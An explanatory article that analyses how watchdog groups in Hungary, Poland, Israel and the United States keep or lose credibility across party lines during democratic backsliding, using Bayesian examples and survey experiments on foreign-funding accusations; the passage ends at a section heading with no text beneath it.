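# How pro-democracy groups keep or lose nonpartisan credibility during democratic backsliding

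## What nonpartisan standing means and how governments attack it

Democratic backsliding occurs when an elected government gradually weakens democratic institutions, usually through formally legal steps. Private organizations that monitor courts, elections and public money tend to object, and the government tends to accuse them of working for the opposition. How far the public believes this accusation depends on the organizations' nonpartisan standing, meaning the belief across party lines that a group would judge any party by the same rules. Groups in Hungary, Poland, Israel and the United States have all faced the accusation. In Hungary and Poland, the governments they criticized have since lost power.

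In August 2026, nine Polish organizations asked Maciej Berek to withdraw as a candidate for the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that reviews Polish laws. Berek had just left the cabinet of Prime Minister Donald Tusk, who called him a "right-hand man," and the groups wrote that such close ties would make the appointment look political whatever his merits (Notes from Poland, 2026). Three of the groups, the Stefan Batory Foundation, the Institute of Public Affairs and the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, had also signed a 2017 letter urging the president to veto court laws passed by Law and Justice (PiS), the party that governed before Tusk (Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, 2017). They were now criticizing the government that replaced PiS, and PiS agreed with them about Berek.

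### The basic terms

In *Time, Space and Information*, a study for the intergovernmental organization International IDEA, Rogers defines backsliding by three conditions. The government came to power through elections. It uses the law to escape constraint and competition while staying within the law's formal limits. Its changes damage core democratic institutions in ways that tilt later elections. The definition therefore excludes military coups and unpopular but ordinary tax reforms.

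The incumbent is the party or leader in office. Entrenchment means changes that make an incumbent hard to remove by fair election, such as filling an election commission with loyalists or steering state advertising to friendly broadcasters until the others run out of money. Civil society is the organizations and movements outside government, including trade unions and religious groups, through which people act together for a public purpose. Watchdogs, a small part of civil society, are private organizations that monitor public power and report abuses or challenge them in court.

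Civil society groups command no votes, but incumbents have reason to attack them because they help hold officials to account. Rogers describes civil society and the press as "diagonal" accountability because they scrutinize officials, as courts and parliaments do, and also help voters act between elections. Efrat and Yair (2024), in *Foreign Agents?*, add that watchdogs can explain what a technical reform will do, encourage protest, and carry information to audiences abroad. In Poland under PiS, they note, civic groups complained of smear campaigns, threats and criminal charges, and a 2017 law gave a government-controlled body the power to distribute civil society funding. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, find that repression of civil society was growing in 30 of the 44 countries where democracy was in decline in 2025. Their report comes from V-Dem, a University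 of Gothenburg project that turns the judgments of several thousand country experts into democracy scores.

Much of this pressure is administrative. Slovakia's constitutional court struck down new reporting duties for nongovernmental organizations (NGOs). Two weeks after the judgment was published, the government announced a large audit of the same organizations under powers it already had. Kalin (2026), in *When civil society repression looks like ordinary administration*, stresses that such an audit may be entirely legitimate, and that outsiders find it hard to tell selective enforcement from routine checking. If a government has already persuaded its voters that watchdogs are party agents, those voters will probably see an audit as routine.

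### Three meanings of "nonpartisan"

The word covers a legal status, a way of behaving and a public perception. Arguments about watchdogs often slide from one to another.

Formal nonpartisanship, the easiest kind to establish, means following legal or organizational rules against supporting parties or candidates. United States tax law, for example, forbids charities from campaigning for or against candidates for office. A charity can obey that rule and still constantly criticize one party.

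Nonpartisan conduct means applying the same rule to every party, which a group can do while taking positions on issues. In Brechenmacher and Carothers's *Examining Civil Society Legitimacy* (2018), a collection of essays by activists from ten countries, César Rodríguez-Garavito describes the Colombian group Dejusticia as objective without being neutral, because it openly sides with victims of human rights violations and denounces violations whichever political camp the perpetrators belong to.

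Perception is what the audience believes, and the audience may not know or care about the other two. Polish civic groups asked two rival majorities for openness in choosing Constitutional Tribunal judges. When the PiS majority put Grzegorz Jędrejek on the Tribunal in February 2017, a coalition that monitored candidates objected to the haste and to a committee session that gave nobody a chance to question him, according to Liberties, a European civil liberties network. In February 2026, with Tusk in power, civic organizations again demanded openness, in the Stefan Batory Foundation's *Apel w sprawie transparentności wyboru sędziów i funkcjonowania Trybunału Konstytucyjnego* (2026). This is nonpartisan conduct on any reasonable reading, but PiS voters may not have heard about the second demand, and those who did may not have thought better of the groups for making it.

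The public can also trust groups that have little independence. Brechenmacher and Carothers report that in Turkey the public often sees organizations that work closely with the state as more legitimate than those that protect their autonomy.

The same distinction arose over Berek's candidacy. Notes from Poland's *Polish PM confirms he wants his right-hand man to be made constitutional court judge* (2026) points out that Berek belongs to no party, and Tusk defended his work in government as "apolitical and nonpartisan." The nine organizations answered that formal status was not enough, because citizens must also be able to recognize a judge's independence. Bogdan Święczkowski, the Tribunal's chief justice and a former deputy minister under PiS, never joined the party either, but few of Tusk's supporters take that as proof of impartiality. Watchdogs that expect judges to appear independent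 have little ground to object when the public expects the same of them.

### The four standard charges

Brechenmacher and Carothers find that governments from Hungary to India make the same four accusations against civic groups: that they are unelected, serve foreign interests, are secretly partisan, and belong to a remote elite. Each accusation combines a claim outsiders can check with a conclusion that may not follow from it.

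The Hungarian government under Viktor Orbán, whose Fidesz party ruled from 2010 to 2026, defended restrictions on NGOs by saying that "no one voted for a single civil organization." Watchdogs are unelected, but that would disqualify them from public argument only if election were a condition for taking part, and in that case companies and churches would have to stay quiet too. Stefánia Kapronczay, who then directed the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, observes in the same collection that Hungary's 2017 law required foreign-funded civic groups to register and label themselves, although the country had had no law on business lobbying since 2012. The accusation has more force against a group that claims to speak for the nation than against one that claims only to have found a breach of the constitution, because a legal finding can be correct whether or not anyone elected the group that made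 it.

The charge that a group serves foreign interests usually starts from a true statement about its funding. Published accounts can show where a grant came from, but showing that the donor directs the work requires further evidence, such as a contract that gives the donor control over findings or an agenda that shifts whenever the donor's interests do. Accusers in Hungary rarely waited for such evidence. In 2018 the magazine Figyelő listed activists and intellectuals as "agents of George Soros," the Hungarian-born American financier. Its editor, Tamás Lánczi, later headed the Sovereignty Protection Office, a state agency that opened investigations of Transparency International Hungary and the news outlet Átlátszó, according to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026).

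Kapronczay doubts that foreign money was the main reason for the attacks on Hungarian organizations. Government-friendly media vilified only the small subset of foreign-supported groups that promoted active citizenship and held the government to account, and Kapronczay expected the Civil Liberties Union to remain a target even if all its donors were Hungarian. Efrat and Yair's Israeli experiment fits that view, since a group's ideology affected opinion of it much more than foreign funding did. A group also cannot always avoid attacks over its funding by choosing its donors carefully. The Guatemalan health-rights organization CEGSS refused all government money to protect its independence, and so came to rely entirely on international grants.

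The accusation that a group is secretly partisan is the most direct challenge to its standing, and it is sometimes correct. Walter Flores, the director of CEGSS, recounts that some Guatemalan politicians used civic organizations to launch their careers, that the organizations often faded once their founders held office, and that other politicians then cited these cases against the whole sector. Good evidence of partisanship would include party money, campaign work by staff, endorsements, and silence when a favored party does what the group condemned in its rival. Governments more often point to meetings with opposition politicians, but these prove little, because anyone who wants to amend a bill has to talk to legislators willing to propose the amendment. Whether the group offered the governing party the same briefing would be better evidence.

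While one party governs, it commits most abuses of state power, and nobody can observe how a watchdog would treat the other side in office. The best evidence on whether the group is partisan therefore becomes available only after power changes hands. Until then, the group can only assert that it is fair. Brechenmacher (2019) notes in *Civil Society Legitimacy in Question* that groups usually claim to stand for universal rights rather than a party's agenda, and that this claim is hard to sustain in a polarized society or where the government is curtailing those rights.

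Salaries, schooling, office addresses and membership rolls give a fair picture of how remote a group is from the public, and the charge of remoteness is partly true of many legal watchdogs. CEGSS accepted that it was partly true of its own work. It had sent urban, internationally educated experts to show officials how public services were failing in indigenous areas, and the officials replied that the experts were politically motivated and had no standing to speak for indigenous people. The group then trained representatives elected by the communities to make the case themselves. Flores believes this partly explains why CEGSS has suffered fewer attacks than similar organizations. Local roots did not protect Migration Aid, a Hungarian group that grew out of a network of hundreds of volunteers. In November 2017 a pro-government magazine printed its name on a mock Islamic State flag. Governments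 can also call a group elite when it is not, and even if the description is accurate, the group may still be right about the law.

### Standing and effectiveness

A group's standing is what each party's voters believe about it. This is separate from its effectiveness, meaning the changes it achieves, such as a withdrawn bill, a court victory or higher turnout. Surveys that measure only overall public trust in NGOs can miss partisan differences in standing, because average trust can be high even if nearly all of one party's voters distrust NGOs.

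A group can help defeat a government and still lose the trust of that government's voters. The Tisza party beat Fidesz in Hungary's election on 12 April 2026, after which Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) called for the repair of years of backsliding. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026) reports that the new parliament voted overwhelmingly on 30 June to abolish the office. Watchdogs may have contributed to that reversal, but it does not show that Fidesz voters came to see them as fair. Some of those voters may have taken the election result as confirmation that the groups had sided with the opposition all along.

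The Berek appeal, by contrast, failed, although it was the kind of act that could get PiS voters to listen. On 4 September the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elected Berek with 226 votes, and only four members of the ruling coalition voted against, according to a later report by Notes from Poland (2026).

Some tactics make a group more effective but weaken its nonpartisan standing. Sharing a stage with opposition parties may draw a larger crowd, but it may also convince people who stayed home that the group has taken a side. A group that doubts there will be another fair election may reasonably accept that loss of standing. But it will still have work to do after the incumbent loses. Rogers cites research by Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr showing that, of the democracies that had begun to recover since 1994, nearly 90 percent failed to regain their earlier level within five years. Rogers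 adds that new governments have an incentive to keep the enlarged powers they inherit. A watchdog then has to criticize former allies, and it helps if the voters who lost are willing to listen.

### Four countries, 2010 to 2026

V-Dem classifies countries by regime type. Liberal democracies combine free and fair elections with working checks on the executive and equal civil liberties. Electoral democracies also hold free and fair elections but have weaker checks. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections that are not free and fair.

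| Country | Main dates | V-Dem type at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2010: Fidesz wins a two-thirds majority. 2011: its majority passes a new constitution. 2017: parliament passes the law on foreign-funded groups. December 2023: parliament passes the Sovereignty Protection Act. April–May 2026: Tisza wins the election and Péter Magyar becomes prime minister. | Electoral autocracy |
| Poland | 2015: PiS takes power and the dispute over Tribunal judges begins. 2017: PiS passes its main court laws. December 2023: Tusk's coalition takes office. 2024–2026: presidents aligned with PiS block parts of its court policy. | Electoral democracy |
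| Israel | January 2023: Benjamin Netanyahu's government presents a plan to limit the courts, and mass protests follow. July 2023: parliament passes one part. January 2024: the Supreme Court strikes that part down. March 2025: parliament changes how Israel selects judges. | Electoral democracy; lost liberal status in 2023 |
| United States | 2017–2021: Donald Trump's first term, which ends after Trump disputes an election defeat and supporters storm the Capitol. January 2025: Trump's second term begins. | Electoral democracy; lost liberal status in 2025 |

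The starting dates for backsliding are partly conventional. Efrat and Yair trace Israeli backsliding to right-wing coalitions of the 2010s and treat 2023 as its peak. For the United States, Nord and colleagues find that the score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025 alone, while the scores for elections held steady. The steady election scores are less informative than they seem, because V-Dem rates elections only in years when a country holds a national one, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented*.

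Governments accused of backsliding reject the term. They commonly argue that voters chose them and that the institutions they changed had escaped voters' control. Orbán defended an "illiberal" democracy in 2014, and his party, Fidesz, won four national elections in a row. According to Reuters' *Hungary's government moves to abolish Orban-era Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026), Fidesz presented the office as a guard against "undue political interference" from abroad. Critics saw it as a way to suppress dissent, and Telex's *A farewell to Hungary's most harmful state institution* (2026) describes talk of "foreign agents" as the main political product of Orbán's last term.

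*The War over the Constitutional Tribunal*, a paper on Poland from the Center for Fundamental Rights, a conservative institute in Budapest, describes a conflict between a nation that expresses its will in elections and an opposing side made up of officials in Brussels and a "juristocracy" of liberal European judges. PiS could also point to a real abuse by its opponents. In October 2015 the outgoing parliament, led by Tusk's party, filled two Tribunal seats that would become vacant only after the election, and the Tribunal later ruled this unconstitutional. Israel's justice minister, Yariv Levin, argued that the Supreme Court had taken powers that no legislature gave it, and that the 2023 plan would return them to elected representatives. The Trump administration holds that the president answers to the voters for the whole executive branch and must therefore be able to direct it, including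 officials who resist.

PiS lost power in Poland's 2023 election and Fidesz in Hungary's 2026 election, which their defenders can fairly count against the grimmer predictions. The defeats do not refute the charge of backsliding, because a government can make itself harder to remove and still lose. Both sides also make such charges. Tusk's government in Poland has ignored every Constitutional Tribunal ruling since it took office, on the ground that PiS seated three of the judges unlawfully, and PiS accuses the government of breaking the constitution.

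## Why a fair watchdog can look partisan

If one party commits most of the violations, a group that judges all parties by the same rule will mostly criticize that party, and so will a group that works for the opposition. A voter who sees only a list of complaints against the government cannot tell which kind of group wrote it.

Community Notes, the correction system on the social network X, shows that an even-handed rule can produce lopsided results. Users propose notes on posts they consider misleading, and X publishes a note only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied notes on English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024. Of the 19,569 published notes, 70 percent concerned posts by Republicans, or 2.3 for every note on a Democrat's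 post. A random sample of posts contained more by Democrats, so posting volume doesn't explain the gap. The ratio depends partly on how the researchers infer a user's party, and one method puts it at 1.7.

A lopsided record proves neither bias nor fairness. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) found political asymmetries in the statements that the American fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact checked. It could not establish whether the checkers favored one side or one side made more false statements, because nobody knows how many false statements each side made in total. Watchdogs have the same problem because there is no complete list of abuses to compare their reports against.

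### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief based on evidence. Suppose an observer thinks a watchdog is equally likely to be fair or secretly partisan for the opposition. The incumbent then commits a violation. A fair group would criticize the violation with probability 0.9, since even a diligent group misses some cases, and a partisan group would criticize it with the same probability.

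The chance that the group is fair and criticizes is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The chance that it is partisan and criticizes is also 0.45. Bayes' rule divides the first number by the sum of the two:

P(fair, given criticism of the incumbent) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.5

The observer has learned nothing about the group, and ten more criticisms of the same kind would leave the belief at 0.5.

Now suppose the opposition commits a violation, perhaps in a city it governs. A fair group again criticizes with probability 0.9, but a partisan group does so with probability only 0.1. The two products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05:

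P(fair, given criticism of the opposition) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9

If the group says nothing, the probabilities reverse. A fair group stays silent with probability 0.1 and a partisan one with probability 0.9:

P(fair, given silence about the opposition) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45) = 0.1

A group's response to a violation by the opposition helps observers judge whether it is fair, because fair and partisan groups respond differently. If the group criticizes the opposition, the odds that it is fair rise ninefold, whatever they were before. Government supporters rarely start from even odds. In the Israeli experiment by Efrat and Yair, people saw groups on the other political side as more threatening. An observer who starts with a 0.1 probability that the group is fair reaches 0.5 after one criticism of the opposition and 0.9 after a second, provided the two cases are independent.

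Under a long-ruling incumbent, a watchdog has few occasions to criticize how the other side governs, so it has the least evidence of its fairness during the years when the incumbent is attacking it. A change of government provides those occasions, as in Hungary and Poland. If the group stayed silent then, many observers would conclude that the old accusation of partisanship was right.

A watchdog can still give some evidence of its fairness while the incumbent rules. It can examine opposition-run cities, or defend the government against false accusations. Suppose a fair group would call a lawful government measure lawful with probability 0.9, and a partisan group would do so with probability 0.4. If an observer initially puts the probability that the group is fair at 0.5, hearing it call the measure lawful should raise that to about 0.69.

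The assumption that fair and partisan groups are equally quick to criticize the incumbent also favors the watchdog. If a partisan group does so with probability 0.99, each criticism is slight evidence that the watchdog is partisan. Ten independent criticisms would lower the belief that it is fair from 0.5 to about 0.28, even if all ten were correct.

### Disputed violations and selected topics

So far the observer has agreed with the group about what a violation is, but some observers will disagree. For example, a PiS voter might believe that the party's court laws returned power to elected representatives, and so expect a fair group to criticize them with probability 0.1 and a partisan group with probability 0.9. When the group criticizes the laws, this voter's belief in its fairness falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Another observer, who sees the same laws as a violation, hears the same criticism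 and stays at 0.5, although both have applied Bayes' rule correctly.

People in backsliding countries often disagree about whether a measure is antidemocratic. Efrat and Yair review research suggesting that citizens often fail to recognize an antidemocratic measure, especially when it is one of many small legal changes. Some measures also match citizens' idea of how democracy should work. A voter who thinks an elected majority should choose the judges may sincerely see a group's objection as an attempt to overturn the election.

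Cases that both camps recognize as violations are valuable to a watchdog. PiS itself objected to Poland's early Constitutional Tribunal appointments of October 2015, for example, so a group that condemned them could show PiS voters that it also applied its rule to PiS's opponents. Objecting to a minor lapse by those opponents would have been much weaker evidence of fairness.

A group can also be partisan in its choice of subjects, even if every report is accurate. If it studies only the courts and the state broadcaster, it will mostly find abuses by whoever runs the national government. That choice may be reasonable, because a national government can do far more damage than a mayor. But an observer sees only the published criticism and cannot tell whether the group looked elsewhere.

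Choosing cases by a rule announced in advance can help a fair watchdog look less partisan. For example, a group might review every nominee to a court, whichever party nominated them, and publish all its reviews, including the favorable ones. Readers could then see how often each party's nominees passed. This takes more staff time than responding to the worst abuses, and it does not settle disputes about the standard used to judge nominees.

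### The temptation to appear balanced

A costly signal is conduct that a partisan group would be unlikely to imitate, such as criticizing its natural allies. In the worked example, criticism of the opposition was strong evidence of fairness because a partisan group was assumed to offer it only one time in ten. If partisan groups learn that occasionally criticizing their allies makes them more credible, they will do it more often. If they did it half the time, the same criticism would raise the belief in fairness only to 0.64. A lawsuit that blocks an ally's important law is better evidence than a mild press release because it does much more damage to a partisan group's own interests.

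Fair groups have an incentive to manage appearances as well. Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) models an adviser who may be fair or biased toward one recommendation, and a decision maker who cannot tell which. In the final round, a fair adviser tells the truth, while a biased one always recommends action. Suppose the adviser's information is right nine times in ten, and the decision maker initially sees a 50% chance that the adviser is fair and a 50% chance that action is warranted. A recommendation to act then raises the probability that action is warranted to only 0.63, compared with 0.9 if the adviser were known to be fair.

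In the earlier round, the fair adviser has to consider whether decision makers will listen later. An adviser who recommends what a biased adviser would recommend loses reputation even if the advice turns out to be right, and one who recommends the opposite gains reputation even if the advice turns out to be wrong. A fair adviser may therefore hold back a true warning to be believed next time. Decision makers who understand this will discount reassuring advice too, and if the concern for reputation is strong enough, they learn nothing from either recommendation. Morris calls this way of trying to stand apart from biased advisers "self-defeating." Concern for reputation also restrains biased advisers and can help decision makers identify them, so its overall effect can be good or bad.

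In an experiment with money at stake, unbiased experts often recommended the worse option when clients had reason to suspect them of bias. Chung and Harbaugh describe the experiment, run with 80 students at Indiana University, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*. Experts knew which of two projects was better for a client and recommended one, and the client could accept it or choose an outside option. When clients knew that both projects paid the expert equally, experts recommended project B in about 10 percent of the cases where A was better. When clients knew only that there was an even chance the expert earned twice as much from A, experts without that incentive recommended B in 51 percent of such cases.

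Clients also rewarded this behavior, accepting 72 percent of the recommendations for B and 52 percent of those for A. Chung and Harbaugh conclude that clients probably did not discount B enough. The experts earned money only when a client accepted one of the projects, which is a cruder motive than a watchdog's. But a watchdog also needs people to act on what it tells them, and it faces a similar temptation to say whatever sounds least like its supposed bias.

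Where partisans are active on both sides, the temptation to look neutral produces false balance. *Special Interests and the Media* (Shapiro, 2016) models a journalist who reports clear evidence as ambiguous for fear of looking captured by an interest group. Shapiro cites a finding that 69 percent of American television news broadcasts on human-caused climate change between 1995 and 2004 gave competing views roughly equal attention. A watchdog makes the same mistake if it declares that "both sides" threaten the courts when one side has done nearly all the damage. It may look fairer for a while, but voters will know less about who is doing the damage.

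Shapiro proposes that journalists disclose their political leanings, which many codes of journalistic ethics advise against. When a reporter with a record of voting Republican says the climate is warming, it is hard to dismiss them as a mouthpiece for environmental groups. For watchdogs, the closest equivalent may be to have lawyers or former officials from the incumbent's political tradition present a finding. This lets a group keep the finding intact, whereas adding a weak complaint about the opposition would make it less clear.

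### How real audiences respond

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to protect a conclusion or loyalty one already has. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) reports an experiment designed to separate it from updating by Bayes' rule, which describes observers with no stake in the answer. Participants answered a factual question with a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A source of unknown reliability then told them which it was. By their own estimate, a truthful source and a false one were equally likely to send either message, so the message should not have changed their trust in the source. Yet their judgments of the source showed politically motivated reasoning on seven topics, including immigration, crime and climate change.

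A government supporter can likewise dismiss a watchdog's criticism of the opposition as staged. If the supporter thinks a partisan group would have been as likely as a fair one to make that criticism, with probability 0.9, it doesn't change their belief in the watchdog's fairness. This suspicion is sometimes reasonable, since partisan groups do sometimes stage their independence. It becomes motivated reasoning when the supporter would accept equally thin evidence of independence from a friendly group.

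Research on source credibility, or how people's opinions of a speaker affect their belief in a message, gives some reason to think that surprising statements can persuade people. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky 2015) draws on a formal model by Calvert in which a biased adviser's advice is especially informative when it goes against the bias. In May 2010, Berinsky tested the idea on about 1,600 Americans, using the false rumor that President Obama's health law would require elderly patients to discuss euthanasia with officials. Some participants read only the rumor. Others also read a correction from medical and retirees' associations, either alone or with a further correction from a Republican or a Democratic politician.

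Fifty percent of people who read no story rejected the rumor, compared with 58 percent of those who read the Republican's correction. In the full sample, the three corrections did not differ significantly. Among respondents who passed two attention checks, the Republican's correction did best with both Republicans and Democrats, although those subgroups were small. Even among these attentive respondents, its advantage over the nonpartisan correction was only marginally significant, and the differences among all the groups were no longer significant a week later.

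In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) tested surprising sources on a question closer to backsliding. Before the 2022 American midterm elections, they showed some participants statements by Republican judges and officials rejecting Donald Trump's claims of fraud in 2020. Among Republicans, 43.8 percent of those who saw the statements accepted that Joe Biden was the rightful winner, compared with 32.5 percent of those who saw unrelated material. The effects were mostly too small to detect in follow-up surveys in December and January, and similar statements by allies of Jair Bolsonaro had less consistent effects in Brazil.

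A plain explanation of election security, paired with a warning about false claims, raised Republican acceptance of Biden's victory to 38.5 percent. That was a smaller gain than the Republican officials produced, but the combined message did better on some other measures and its effects lasted somewhat longer. In a later experiment, Carey and colleagues left out the warning and the facts still raised confidence in elections, which suggests that the facts were responsible for the effect. A watchdog can offer such information without finding a dissenter in the governing party, for example by explaining how a country appoints its judges and what a new law would change. Outside experts quoted in Scientific American's *Voting Integrity Messages Fight Misinformation in the Lab* questioned how well such messages work beyond an experiment.

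Both experiments mainly measured belief in a claim or support for a policy, so they do not show that participants came to see the speaker as fair. The surprising speakers were also politicians and officials whose party readers could see. A watchdog that criticizes the opposition surprises only people who already think it favors the opposition and who notice the criticism. In Berinsky's experiment, 45 percent of participants failed at least one attention check, even though the researcher gave them the story to read.

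Outside an experiment, few people follow a watchdog's whole record. Suppose an observer hears about only one in five of its criticisms. If the opposition commits a violation and the observer hears no criticism from the group, the observer's estimate of the probability that the group is fair should fall only from 0.5 to about 0.46, because the group may well have criticized the violation without the observer hearing about it. An observer who assumes the group said nothing will lower the estimate to 0.1. A group can therefore criticize both sides and still lose credibility with government supporters if the outlets they follow report only its criticism of the government.

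## What survey experiments show

Most of the experiments described so far measured whether people believed a claim, but others have measured what people think of the organization that makes it. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different versions of a short text and then ask everyone the same questions. Because assignment is random, a clear difference in the average answers is probably due to the text. Respondents usually answer right after reading, so it is unclear how long any effect lasts.

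### Foreign money and foreign plots

Efrat and Yair surveyed 2,613 Israelis online between 3 and 8 January 2023. Each respondent read a passage of about 90 Hebrew words that explained what an NGO is, gave three Israeli examples and said where many of the groups got their money. Four of the six versions described liberal groups funded mostly by European governments, the United States government, foreign private donors or Israeli citizens. The other two described conservative groups funded mostly by foreign private donors or Israeli citizens. Efrat and Yair did not pair conservative groups with foreign governments because those governments mostly fund liberal groups, so the passage would have been false.

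Respondents then rated eight statements, which Efrat and Yair combined into two scales running from 0 to 1. The first measured negative perceptions of NGOs, covering three of the four standard charges, all but remoteness, and the claim that NGOs have too much influence. The second measured support for restrictions that would keep NGOs out of controversial political matters and parliamentary committees, ban their foreign funding, and make them disclose who is behind them.

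Foreign funding raised negative perception from 0.48 to 0.54, or by 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Support for restrictions was 0.61 whether the money came from abroad or from Israelis. For liberal groups, it also made no difference which foreigners were paying.

Efrat and Yair conclude that citizens see no need to single out foreign-funded groups for repression. But 0.61 is above the middle of the scale, so respondents leaned toward restricting groups with either kind of funding. The disclosure item probably raised the figure, since many people who value watchdogs also want to know who funds them. The passage may also have been too weak to change many minds. Israeli politicians had attacked foreign-funded groups for years, and respondents who already believed that liberal NGOs depend on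 European money could easily have ignored one sentence about Israeli donors.

A stronger accusation had a wider effect in North America. For *Muddying the Waters* (2024), Chow and Levin surveyed 2,563 American adults in August 2020 and 2,664 Canadian adults in March and April 2021. Respondents read about an imaginary 2025 protest in which a well-known environmental, Black or Indigenous group led 5,000 people against an oil pipeline. About a third read that no foreign country had interfered. The rest read that their country's main intelligence agencies were 75 or 100 percent certain that Russia, Norway or Saudi Arabia had given the protesters money or training to sabotage domestic fuel production.

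Accusing protesters of receiving foreign help raised the share of respondents who agreed that the government should arrest them by about 8 percentage points in the United States and 11 in Canada. It lowered the share who agreed that the government should concede to the protesters' demands by about 6 points in each country. The results showed no difference between money and training, or between help that began before the protests and help that came later, although Chow and Levin had expected money and earlier help to do more damage. There was also no clear difference based on which foreign country or protest group was involved.

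The effects in Israel and North America were similar in size. Judging by the figures Chow and Levin report, the accusation moved the average answer on arrests by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the United States and a little over a third of a point in Canada. On a 0-to-1 scale, those shifts are about 0.06 and 0.09, close to the 0.06 by which foreign funding worsened perceptions in Israel. But Israelis who thought slightly worse of foreign-funded groups did not want to restrict them more, whereas Americans and Canadians became more willing to see protesters arrested.

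Differences between the texts probably explain much of this. The Israeli passage described ordinary funding, gave the donors no motive and quoted no accuser. The North American text described foreign agents helping protesters in order to damage the reader's own country, and cited intelligence agencies in support. Someone could reasonably want the police to break up a sabotage plot and see nothing wrong with a German grant to a human rights group. The studies also differ in country, type of organization and the penalties covered in their questions, so these two alone can't show how much each difference contributed.

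Chow and Levin call the accusations in their experiment credible, but they did not test a weak one, such as a politician's claim with nothing to back it up. Accusations did about as much damage when the agencies were 75 percent certain as when they were 100 percent certain, so admitting a little doubt does not seem to protect the accused. Chow and Levin believe that persuading the public takes both a credible leader and corroboration from government agencies, and real accusers often lack the corroboration. In 2019 a Belgian minister claimed to have learned from the intelligence services that foreign powers were directing climate protests, and Belgian intelligence denied it soon after. The experiment is therefore a better guide to what a government can achieve with an official finding than with a speech. Governments that control investigative agencies can arrange official findings, as Hungary's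 did with its Sovereignty Protection Office, although voters may trust such an office less than respondents trusted the agencies in the experiment.

The accusation also raised support for arrests among people who shared the protesters' cause. Chow and Levin compared respondents at the 80th percentile of concern for the environment with those at the 20th. Among Americans, support rose by 12 points in the more concerned group and 4 points in the less concerned one. Among Canadians, it rose by 14 and 11 points. Chow and Levin infer that environmentalists felt betrayed, but they had not planned this comparison in advance. It is also possible that people with little sympathy for the protesters already favored arrests, so their support had less room to rise.

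The accusation changed respondents' views of the protesters but not their views on pipelines or fracking. Supporters of a watchdog in the same position might still want independent courts but no longer want to hear about them from that watchdog. Support for concessions fell partly because the accusation made the protesters seem less committed to their stated cause. Chow and Levin estimate that this explains 18 percent of the drop in the United States and 15 percent in Canada, which leaves most of it unexplained.

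### Which side the group is on

In Israel, political distance between the respondent and the group had a much larger effect than the source of the group's money. Efrat and Yair tested the effect of this distance by comparing left-wing and right-wing respondents who had read about liberal or conservative groups. They used only the four versions in which the money came from foreign private donors or Israeli citizens, because those existed for both kinds of group.

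| Measure (0 to 1) | Respondents | Liberal groups | Conservative groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative perception | Left-wing | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Negative perception | Right-wing | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Support for restrictions | Left-wing | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Support for restrictions | Right-wing | 0.73 | 0.59 |

Ideological mismatch worsened perceptions by 0.15 among left-wing respondents and 0.18 among right-wing ones, about three times as much as foreign funding did. It also raised support for restrictions by 0.13 to 0.14, while foreign funding had no detectable effect. A liberal group that replaced all its foreign donors with Israeli ones could therefore expect the right to view it only slightly more favorably, and support for restricting it would probably not fall.

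Efrat and Yair emphasize that both camps were harsher on the other side's groups. But conservative groups got similar, lukewarm ratings from left-wing respondents (0.50) and right-wing respondents (0.47), while the camps' ratings of liberal groups were 0.30 apart. Years of government attacks on liberal NGOs could have produced this pattern, as could a general suspicion of NGOs among people on the right that extends, more mildly, to conservative ones. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it did not vary what respondents had heard from politicians beforehand.

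It is also unclear how much of the mismatch effect is what Efrat and Yair call motivated reasoning. A right-wing Israeli who opposes Yesh Din's goals could think it has too much influence without being biased. Answers on the perception scale are also hard to compare, because respondents who read about liberal groups had to say whether NGOs were tied to left-wing parties, while those who read about conservative groups had to say whether NGOs were tied to right-wing parties. Agreeing that a group has ties to a party one dislikes is a different complaint from agreeing that it has ties to one's own. However, the questions about restrictions did not name a party, and mismatch had a large effect there too.

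The main limitation for watchdogs is that every version of the experiment described the groups as liberal or conservative. Efrat and Yair give four examples in a summary of the study. On the liberal side, Yesh Din documents abuses against Palestinians in the West Bank, and Sikkuy promotes equality between Jewish and Arab citizens. On the conservative side, Im Tirtzu is a nationalist campaign group, and Regavim campaigns against unauthorized Palestinian and Bedouin building. None of the four works mainly on courts or elections. Efrat and Yair may be right that people in a polarized country view even neutral groups through a political lens, but their experiment did not test this. It measured the penalty for being on the other side, and a group with a record of suing both left-wing and right-wing governments might have fared better.

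Another version of the passage could test this by describing such a group. If right-wing respondents rated it close to 0.47, as they did conservative groups, its even-handed record would have removed nearly all of the penalty. A rating close to 0.65 would mean that the record had not helped.

On 4 January, the second day of the survey, Israel's justice minister announced the plan to limit the courts. Most of the fieldwork therefore took place in the first days of a bitter dispute, which may have made respondents think more in terms of political camps than they would have a month earlier. The results also may not hold for the months of protest that followed. The sample was 52 percent right-wing and 22 percent left-wing, and Arab citizens made up 12 percent of it, compared with 21 percent of the population. Efrat and Yair excluded centrists, about a quarter of the sample, from the analysis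 of mismatch. A claim to nonpartisanship may matter most to centrists, since they have less reason to sort groups into friends and enemies.

### The cost of an endorsement

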